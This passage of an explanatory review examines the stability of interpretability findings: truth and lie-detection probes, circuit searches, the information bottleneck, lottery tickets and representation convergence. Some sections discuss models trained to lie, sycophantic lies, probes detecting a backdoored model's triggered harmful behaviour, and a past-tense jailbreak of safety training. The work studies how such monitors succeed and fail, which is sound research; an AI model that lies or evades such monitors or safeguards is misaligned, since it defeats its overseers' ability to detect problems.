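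The direction also depended on the model's size. True and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in the model with 13 billion parameters, but in the same direction in the model with 70 billion. The choice of token mattered too, since activations at the full stop mainly separated true statements from false ones, while those at the last word sometimes grouped statements by the word itself, such as all those ending in "China".

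*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that choosing a layer by a probe's score on simple statements can be misleading. Probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

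*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the type of probe. The differences between model sizes fit this explanation, but the paper uses a low threshold for successful transfer, counting any AUROC above 0.5.

A truth direction could arise from ordinary training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on text that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so recognising that one statement was false helped to predict the next. The model quickly memorised individual facts and much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a direction. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. If truth directions usually arise this way, they may partly track the sort of text the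 model is reading as well as whether a sentence is true.

### Do probes for truth and lying transfer?

To be useful as monitors, truth probes have to work on questions and lies that were not in their training data.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of several question-answering tasks and found that most failed to transfer to the others. The cosine similarity between two probes' directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, was below 0.5 for most pairs. The paper calls such pairs nearly orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 activations would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.4 would still be a large overlap.

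*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more success with Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lies, where a model says what the user wants to hear, and on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which is well below chance, so it had found a related direction but with the sign reversed. Yet a probe trained on all the data worked on every dataset.

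These two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. With thousands of activations, many directions can separate the true and false examples in one dataset, and training picks one of them. Two probes trained on different datasets can therefore point in different directions even if a third direction would work for both. The failures show that one dataset is not enough to find the common direction. But a probe that succeeds after training on every dataset may still miss a type of lie that none of them included.

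Role-play is one such gap. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers, which people reviewed. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods. The probes did particularly badly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting role-play.

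*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared two activation probes with a detector that used the probabilities of the model's answers and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. When a prompt led 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie, all four methods worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Both probes and the probability-based detector were much less accurate on these models. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, but this is partly because Cooney had used the models' written reasoning to verify their beliefs.

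*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that Haller and colleagues found truth probes to be sensitive even to small changes such as paraphrases and typing errors. It also cites evidence that training on varied datasets improves transfer, and that some probes for long answers carry over from one model to another.

Further training of the model can also move the directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred much better between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods in base models than in the chat models made from them. Probes therefore need to be tested again after a model is fine-tuned.

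### Does the model use the information?

A model may contain information that later layers ignore. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, then checked whether the model would label them true. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model treated the false statements as true as confidently as it does statements that are actually true. They compared logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, with a simpler method that subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

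| Training data | Method | Effect, 13 billion parameters | Effect, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Statements about cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| The same statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| The same statements and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.81 |
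| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The methods produced truth probes with very similar accuracy on these statements, but in the smaller model their effects ranged from 0.13 to 0.85. Marks and Tegmark think logistic regression tilts the probe's direction to avoid interference from other features, which helps the probe classify the statements but moves it away from the direction the model uses. A researcher who tested only logistic regression on the smaller model could have concluded that the model makes little use of truth.

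The last row complicates the opposite conclusion, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts changed the model's judgement almost as much as the truth directions did. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on these Spanish statements, so some of the effect attributed to truth may come from probability. Repeating the experiment on negated statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would be a better test.

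Another method, amnesic probing, removes a direction instead of adding one:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model then does worse at a task, it was probably using something along that direction. If its performance doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

A monitor can be useful without this kind of evidence. The same review describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. A linear probe detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. A monitor only has to detect the problem, so later layers don't need to use the same direction. But the direction does have to work on new data, and Cooney's results with trained liars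 suggest that one impressive result is not enough to assume it will.

### Do circuits survive new data?

Claims about circuits are more ambitious, since a circuit is supposed to show which parts of a network produce a behaviour. To find one, researchers write prompts that call for the behaviour and altered versions that call for a different answer. For each connection between components, they measure how much the output changes when they replace the connection's normal value with its value from the altered prompt. They average these effects over all the prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages. Measuring every effect exactly takes a lot of computation, so most studies approximate the effects.

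Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) cite Yu and Kumbier's framework in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They tested the stability of the circuits they found for three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

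| What changed | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement (bootstrap) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The last row leaves out one of the three tasks, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others. Each bootstrap resample leaves out about 37% of the prompts on average, which makes the bootstrap a harsher test than it may seem. Even so, a circuit that describes how a model does a task should not change this much. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples.

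The approximation causes only part of the variation between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly in GPT-2, the standard deviation of a typical connection's effect across prompts was still about half the mean. With the approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Changing the settings of the search had even larger effects. In one version of Llama, Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on a task where the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. Six of the resulting circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20. Yet one of these had 10 connections and another 28, and their overlap of 0.086 means they shared only 3. Very different circuits can therefore perform about equally well, as Breiman found for statistical models and called the Rashomon effect.

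Méloux and colleagues stress that instability is consistent with two explanations. Several circuits may fit the behaviour equally well, in which case even unlimited data would not single one out. Or the estimates may just be noisy, in which case more prompts or a better approximation would make them agree.

Some of the disagreement is less interesting because the circuits don't reproduce the full model's answers. On another task, working out who receives something, the seven Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. All seven would have failed the prediction screen in PCS before anyone compared their structure.

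Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a preregistered multiverse analysis of this second task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices, such as the metric and the way of altering prompts, using only options that other researchers had published. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, saying which layers were responsible and how widely the circuit was spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of analyses) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28%) attributed it to late layers. Using the same metric throughout, the most influential of the seven choices, only reduced the disagreement to 59%.

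Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for randomly chosen circuits. So the search finds real information about the model, but two careful analysts could still easily contradict each other.

Mahale tested whether circuits that look different still do the same thing by checking whether pairs of circuits were right on the same examples. They agreed 60% of the time, but Cohen's κ was 0.015, so the agreement was barely above chance. This suggests that the circuits do behave differently, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. A third of the circuits had just 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right only about half the time on a task that the full model almost always gets right. Those circuits would also have failed a prediction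 screen. Among the largest circuits, agreement was 92%.

All of these figures come from one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on a second model.

### Keeping only what survives

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a way to make circuits more stable when the data changes. They delete examples at random, run any existing circuit search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component stays in the circuit only if it appears in more than a set share τ of the runs, such as 95%. The method leaves out components that appear too inconsistently to decide.

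They proved that, with 99.9% confidence, the decisions about the remaining components would stay the same after any r changes to the original data, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here p is the probability of deleting each example. In the main image experiments τ was 0.95 and p was 0.6, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. With larger datasets the guarantee could cover up to 59 changes. Because the runs can share most of their calculations, the procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

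The stable circuits were also smaller. On the task of working out who receives something, GPT-2 needed 12.9% of its connections instead of 30% to answer every prompt correctly. In an image classifier, circuits for 100 types of object kept 34% of the components instead of 70%, and their accuracy rose from 83% to 95%.

The accuracy figures for images need careful interpretation. The full classifier was right on 78% of the same photographs, and on a set of especially difficult ones it scored 7% while the certified circuits scored 94%. A circuit that does so much better than the model is a poor description of how the model behaves. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own object, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get every crocodile right.

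The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, not changes to the metric or to how the prompts are altered. In Mahale's study, changing the metric affected the conclusions far more than changing the sample of prompts did.

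## What became of other well-known findings?

Other groups have also re-tested well-known claims about how networks learn and what their parts do. The results varied widely across five of these claims. Researchers narrowed the claim that networks learn by compressing information, and replaced the first version of the lottery ticket hypothesis with a better one. Neurons that respond to a single class exist, but they matter less than people assumed. The claims about induction heads have held up well. Researchers still dispute whether different models converge on one representation.

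### Does training compress information?

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, proposed a general account of learning. They measured how much information each layer carries about the input X and about the correct label. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If the input fully determines a layer's activations T, it equals the entropy H of those activations:

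I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T)

For example, a layer that responds differently to each of 4,096 equally likely inputs carries 12 bits about the input. A layer with only two equally likely responses carries 1 bit.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes, and reported two phases of training. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, they lost information about the input, as if the network were discarding irrelevant detail. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of training, in which each adjustment uses a small random batch of examples. They believed compression largely explained why networks don't overfit, which would mean doing well on their training examples but badly on new ones.

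The researchers repeated the measurements with 50 sets of initial parameters, so the result did not depend on one particular set. But every network used the same activation function, the formula a neuron applies to the sum of its inputs. This function, tanh, maps every value into the range from −1 to 1, and the researchers sorted these values into 30 equal bins to calculate the information.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code. The compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

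They explained the difference with a single neuron. When its weight is small, its tanh outputs lie near zero and fall into few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs first spread over more bins. Once the weight is large, almost all outputs are close to −1 or 1, so they fall into the two outermost bins and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading out as the weight grows. The drop under tanh comes from the bins, which are not part of the network. Without bins or added noise, the mutual information would generally be infinite.

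Saxe and colleagues also tested the supposed cause and benefit of compression. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every adjustment used the whole training set, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression. When trained on only 30% of the data, they compressed but still overfitted. Some simple linear networks did well on new data without compressing. In support of part of the original intuition, a network with 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones did lose information about the useless inputs, but while it was learning from the useful ones, not in a later phase.

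The original researchers replied that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, tried to settle the argument by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values, so they could calculate the information exactly instead of estimating it. Over 50 runs of each type, both tanh and ReLU networks compressed information in the output layer. Among the hidden layers, only the last one in the tanh networks did so. A ReLU network that passed images of digits through a layer of only two neurons also showed small compression phases, so both sides were partly right. In larger networks, the exact measure hardly changed, so it was of little use for studying them.

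More recent evidence also weakens the link between compression and good performance. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose neurons in the layers under study could only be on or off. They mostly measured layers of ten neurons or fewer, because 10,000 test images are too few to estimate information reliably in wider layers. In a large majority of experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. They then compared final information with accuracy in 19 combinations of data, architecture and layer. More compression went with significantly lower accuracy in 12 combinations and significantly higher accuracy in four, though two of the 12 involved layers too wide for a reliable estimate. One likely reason is that a network can compress its input by discarding useful as well as useless information.

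Researchers have returned to the idea in work on language models. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) found the two phases in OLMo2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the model with 1 billion drifted away from the theoretical optimum in the second phase. Across 47 open models, those closer to the optimum tended to score higher on benchmarks (correlation 0.52). These models come from only six families, so they are not independent evidence.

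Conklin and colleagues used another estimator, based on the directions of the activations. They don't claim that it measures the true amount of information, and it may instead detect activations clustering together. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, had concluded that many earlier plots were compatible with this kind of geometric compression. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also describes expansion followed by compression in the geometry of language models. In a toy model, the compression disappeared when all tokens were equally common or when the representation was no longer a bottleneck. So some networks go through a compression phase under some conditions, but this is not a general law of training, and there is little evidence that it explains why networks do well on new data.

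### Were lottery tickets lucky from the start?

Developers can often remove 90% of a trained network's parameters without reducing its accuracy. But if they train such a small network from scratch, it usually does worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could have trained alone, reaching the same accuracy in no more steps. They called it a winning ticket because it happened to receive good initial values. To find one, they followed four steps:

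1. Train the full network.
2. Remove the parameters closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining parameters to their original initial values.
4. Train the smaller network, and repeat the process to shrink it further.

Frankle and Carbin trained a "ticket", a subnetwork with its original starting values, from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The ticket had 21% of the parameters and reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With new random starting values, the same subnetwork took 2.5 times as long as the ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate. These averages came from five tickets, each reinitialised three times, so the result was fairly consistent across seeds. In deeper networks, however, it depended on the learning rate, and other groups found that the method failed in larger networks with standard settings.

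Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, confirmed these failures and looked for the reason. They made two copies of a network and trained them on the same data in different random orders, with different random alterations to the images. They then blended the two sets of trained parameters, W₁ and W₂:

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

They tried 30 values of α from 0 to 1. If the error of the blended network never rose by 2 percentage points or more, they called the original network stable to the noise of training. This kind of stability is a property of a network, so it is a narrower idea than the stability of a finding. At initialisation, only the smallest network was stable, and the blends of the others did no better than random guessing. But the others became stable early in training, for example after 3% of it for ResNet-20 and 20%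 for ResNet-50.

Frankle and colleagues then changed the third step of the original method. They reset the remaining parameters to their values from shortly after training began, rather than to their initial values.

| Network | Images | Accuracy lost when reset to the start (points) | When the subnetwork became stable (% of training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
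| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 2.4 | 3.5 |

In the four larger networks, subnetworks reset to their starting values were about as accurate as the same subnetworks with new random values. Subnetworks reset to around the point where they became stable were as accurate as the full networks.

The special learning rates that had made the original method work in ResNet-20 and VGG-16 provide further support. Frankle and Carbin chose them only because they produced winning tickets, but these rates also made the subnetworks stable from the start. This is still an association, since none of these experiments changed stability while holding everything else fixed. The association is also clearest for small subnetworks, because even randomly chosen subnetworks can match the full network when most of the parameters remain.

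The revised claim is that subnetworks able to train alone emerge early in training, once the order of the data no longer has much effect on where training ends up. This claim is less striking than the original, because developers must first train the full network for a while, but it applies to many more networks. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) notes that researchers have since found such subnetworks in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Blending has also become a common way to study tickets, according to *Find A Winning Sign* (2025).

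It is less clear how much the initial values matter. The choice of which parameters to keep does not carry over to a network with a new seed. Two trained networks may contain similar neurons in a different order, so Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, rearranged the choice to fit the new network. This significantly improved accuracy, which suggests that some of the apparent luck of the original initial values was due to mismatched neurons in the new network.

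*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) describes similar tests on networks that learn a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single value. In two image classifiers, both tickets with new initial values and tickets with connections shuffled within each layer performed nearly as well as the original tickets. The share of parameters kept in each layer therefore seems to matter a lot. But the original tickets did best in every comparison, so their structure and initial values also had some effect.

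### Do networks depend on neurons that respond to one class?

Some neurons in an image classifier respond much more strongly to one class, such as dogs, than to any other. These neurons are easy to interpret, and many researchers believed that the classifier's performance depended on them. The obvious test is ablation, which means setting a neuron's output to zero and measuring how much accuracy falls.

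*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos et al., 2018) found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two had a correlation of −0.43, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers.

Whether selective neurons seemed important depended partly on how researchers measured the damage from removing them. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, describes an analysis by Zhou and colleagues that used the largest loss of accuracy on any single class. Some highly selective neurons were critical for one class, but many were unimportant, and the correlation between selectivity and this loss was only about 0.22 in magnitude. Overall accuracy can hide such effects, because failing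 completely on one of 1,000 equally common classes lowers it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Amjad and colleagues removed several neurons together and found selectivity mildly beneficial, possibly because other neurons can compensate when researchers remove only one.

Ablation also has a more basic limit. It can show whether a trained network uses a neuron, but not whether the network had to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos made this point in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss:

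total loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

Training reduces the total loss, so a positive α encourages selective neurons and a negative α discourages them. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the two researchers conclude from the results that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can make them worse.

Ranadive and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, used the same extra term at different points in training. They also found that removing neurons from a fully trained ResNet-50 did less damage when they started with the most selective ones than when they chose neurons at random. A later account of their study calls selective neurons a "vestigial remnant of early training".

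The selective neurons existed, but researchers had misjudged their importance. Repeating the original observation with more random seeds would probably have kept turning up selective neurons without revealing the mistake. The correction applies only to selectivity for whole classes. Ukita found in 2018 that removing neurons highly selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

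### Why did induction heads hold up?

If a text mentions "Anna Kowalska" and later repeats "Anna", a language model can predict "Kowalska" by looking back at what followed "Anna" the first time. An attention head that does this is called an induction head. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as models become better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to improve later predictions.

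Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, describe this as a success and call induction heads arguably the best-studied mechanism in language models. They are confident because the association appears throughout training and in different settings. It also fits the *PolyPythias* runs, where models learned to copy strings when the relevant heads began to attend to the right earlier tokens.

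The claim about induction heads may have held up partly because it describes a kind of mechanism without specifying which head carries it out. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that followed several circuits through training and across model sizes. The general mechanisms stayed the same, but the components involved changed considerably. In another study, the heads most responsible for distinguishing between senses of a word were in different layers depending on the seed. A claim about head 5 in layer 6 is therefore much less likely to hold after retraining than the claim that models of this kind develop heads that copy.

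The link between induction heads and in-context learning has become more complicated. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training. Yin and Steinhardt reported in 2025 that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their parameters. Induction heads are a stable finding, but they don't explain all in-context learning.

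### Do different models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

To test this, researchers can give pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compare the activations. A local measure checks whether each picture has the same nearest neighbours as its caption. For example, if a photograph of a tram lies close to photographs of buses and trains in the vision model, its caption should lie close to theirs in the language model. A global measure compares the arrangement of all the items at once.

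Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making models wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores even without real convergence. Depth can raise the score when researchers report the best match between any two layers. There are 144 possible pairs between two 12-layer models and 2,304 between two 48-layer models, so the deeper models have many more chances to match well by luck.

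They corrected for this by shuffling the data to estimate the scores expected by chance. In an invented example with 1,000 pictures, a picture and its caption share 3 of their 10 nearest neighbours on average. Matching the captions to the pictures at random lowers that average from 3 to about 0.1, so the original score is far above chance. Even a global score of 0.6 would be no better than chance if shuffled data also gave 0.6.

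After this correction, the apparent convergence on global measures largely disappeared. Vision and language models still had similar nearest neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours no longer matched. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on which things are close to each other.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) re-tested 204 pairs of models and reached a partly different conclusion. It used corrected versions of a local measure and of a different global measure, which compares a skeleton of links between the items. When the test required only loose agreement about how similar two items are, scores on both measures generally rose with the size of the vision model. As the test became stricter, the scores fell substantially and the advantage of larger models faded.

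Both re-tests suggest that models agree more on which items are related than on exactly how similar they are. Whether they also agree on the overall arrangement seems to depend on which global measure is used, and neither is obviously the right one. Even strong agreement would not show that the models had converged on reality. They may agree because their training data came from similar sources, and recalculating the similarity of existing models can't rule that out.

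### Should researchers check claims throughout training?

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI research focuses too much on finished models. Researchers usually ask why a model gave a certain answer, when they could ask why training produced a model that behaves as it does. An answer to the second question could apply to every model that the same training produces.

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to follow a mechanism or behaviour through training, test it with other seeds, sizes, data and languages, and state which differences they regard as noise. Researchers who average over seeds, for instance, assume that the details of a single run don't need explaining. Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a model's properties before training ends, correcting a run that is going wrong, and designing training to produce the properties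 that developers want. Scaling laws already predict loss, but researchers have had much less success predicting biases or safety.

Experiments during training can provide evidence that one development helps cause another, whereas in a finished model researchers can only observe that the two occur together. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of grammatical structure shortly before they become much better at grammar. They changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it helped cause the later improvement.

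As with probes, an untrained network is a useful baseline. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to influence the output, can look plausible even when the network's parameters are still random. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can try to interpret, can also produce plausible results on such a network. They can find different features when researchers change only the autoencoder's own random seed.

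Some developers object that experiments and benchmarks already improve models without deeper theory, and that safety problems need fixes now. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but point out that many are brittle. For example, users have got around safety training by asking a question in the past tense. This shows that current fixes are inadequate, but it doesn't yet show that better theories of training would prevent such failures.

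The five re-tested findings give the proposal mixed support. Experiments during training corrected the view of selective neurons and led to the better version of the lottery ticket hypothesis. But Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had also followed their networks throughout training, in 50 runs, and other researchers found their mistake only by changing the activation function and the measurement method. Researchers found the inflated scores for convergence by using shuffled data, without any new training. Testing a claim in varied settings and with other measures is therefore at least as important as following it through training.

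## Can a stable finding be false, or an unstable one true?

Both happen. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw their networks compress information with all 50 sets of initial parameters, but the effect disappeared from the hidden layers when others changed the activation function. Compression was therefore stable across seeds but wrong as a general account of learning. Conversely, a gender correlation of 0.1 can be a correct measurement of one BERT checkpoint even though a checkpoint from another seed gives 0.7. So a stability test can't settle whether a finding is true.

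### The argument for stability

The usual reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A general claim about neural networks covers runs and analyses that researchers could equally well have carried out but didn't.
2. One run, analysed in one way, is a single case.
3. So without a test of stability, the evidence supports the claim only for that case.

Yu and Kumbier make a similar argument about data analysis in general, calling stability "a prerequisite for knowledge". They think that if no principle favours one way of cleaning the data or one algorithm over another, researchers can learn only what is stable across the appropriate choices.

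The first premise is true only of general claims. The second is true, but it is too weak to justify the conclusion in the third line.

### One model or many?

A claim about one trained model needs testing with other reasonable prompts, metrics and scoring rules but, as with the BERT checkpoints, not with new seeds. The claim may stop being true when a company updates the model.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what would justify the claims many researchers want to make about language models in general. Trott describes a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of such models would look like. The models available to study were built for particular scientific or commercial reasons. Ten Pythia models trained from different seeds are a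 fair sample of what Pythia's training produces, but a poor sample of language models in general. Researchers should therefore state which models a general claim covers.

It should also state what is supposed to stay the same. Trott lists five ways in which a component of one model can correspond to a component of another:

| Kind of consistency | What the models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job |
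| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in a similar way |
| Configurational | It occupies a similar region in the space of parameters or activations |

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads appeared around step 1,000 in all of them, after about 2 billion tokens. Training step alone explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token. Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads usually formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

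The agreement on timing is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate highly even if they differ in detail. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. Still, the experiment shows that a finding can be stable in one respect and unstable in another. Some instability is meaningless. For example, heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 1 to do the same job after retraining.

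One objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in any new model, which would leave little need to generalise from old ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need concepts for describing how the models resemble each other. In practice, current circuit searches also give different results when researchers change the settings, so each new finding would need its own stability test.

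### How much does one run show?

A single case can support a wider claim if researchers already know how much such cases vary. Jordan's small image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across seeds, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2, or about 0.21 points. If one run of a new method beats one run of the old method by 1 point, a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the gain, assuming the new method varies about as much as the old one. In the Greek study, the standard deviation was 4.4 points. The same calculation gives 6.2 points, so a 1-point gain from single runs would be almost no evidence that the new method is better.

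Evidence of stability can therefore come from earlier experiments, although relying on it is risky when the test changes. D'Amour and colleagues found that the random seed affected their image classifiers far more on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones.

A single run can prove or refute some claims. A run that learns to add 40-digit numbers shows that such a model can learn to do it, and a run that fails refutes the claim that every run does.

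A study can also include hundreds of runs but only one data set or one analysis. DeepMind fitted Chinchilla's scaling law to over 400 models, but the published interval for the exponent came from one faulty fit, so researchers have to count seeds, data sets and analyses separately.

The argument therefore justifies only a weaker conclusion, that a single result gives little support to a general claim without evidence, from the same or comparable experiments, that such results are stable.

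Evidence of this kind is much easier to get for seeds than for analyses. A researcher can draw 25 seeds at random and use ordinary statistics to estimate how far the result is likely to hold for the rest, but can't randomly sample all reasonable analyses because nobody has a list of them. Philosophers of science have debated for decades how strongly agreement between hand-picked analyses supports a finding.

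### Truth and independent lies

Biologists who model populations have to simplify so much that a result may reflect the simplifications instead of nature. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it differently, and trusting the results they share, even though each model is partly false.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates the idea with a simple model of V prey and P predators:

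dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators per prey caught. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a and V = m/(ab). The ratio of predators to prey is therefore:

P/V = rb/m

A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so it lowers this ratio. In an invented example with r = 1, b = 0.1 and m = 0.5, there are 20 predators for every 100 prey. If the pesticide changes r to 0.8 and m to 0.7, there are only 11. The prey has gained relative to its predators, an effect biologists call the Volterra principle.

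Real habitats can support only a limited number of prey, K. Adding this limit changes the ratio to r(abK − m)/(aKm), but the pesticide still lowers it, so the principle is robust to this change. The simple model's equations also predict that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles for ever. That prediction is not robust, because the endless cycles disappear once K is included.

### When all the tests share a flaw

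Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended Levins's idea to measurements, experiments and theories, and used probability to explain its appeal. If n independent methods each have a probability p of giving a wrong result, the probability that all of them do is pⁿ. This falls quickly as n grows, but only if the methods really are independent.

The next table uses invented numbers. Each method has a 20% chance of being misleading. In the last column, half of that chance comes from a flaw that all the methods share, such as a mistake in the data.

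| Number of methods that agree | Chance that all mislead, if independent | Chance that all mislead, with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

If the methods share a flaw, the chance never falls below 10%, however many of them agree. Wimsatt calls the result illusory robustness, and gives an example from evolutionary biology. Group selection is the idea that a trait can spread because it benefits whole groups, even if it harms the individuals that have it. Almost all of twelve mathematical models had implied that group selection would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

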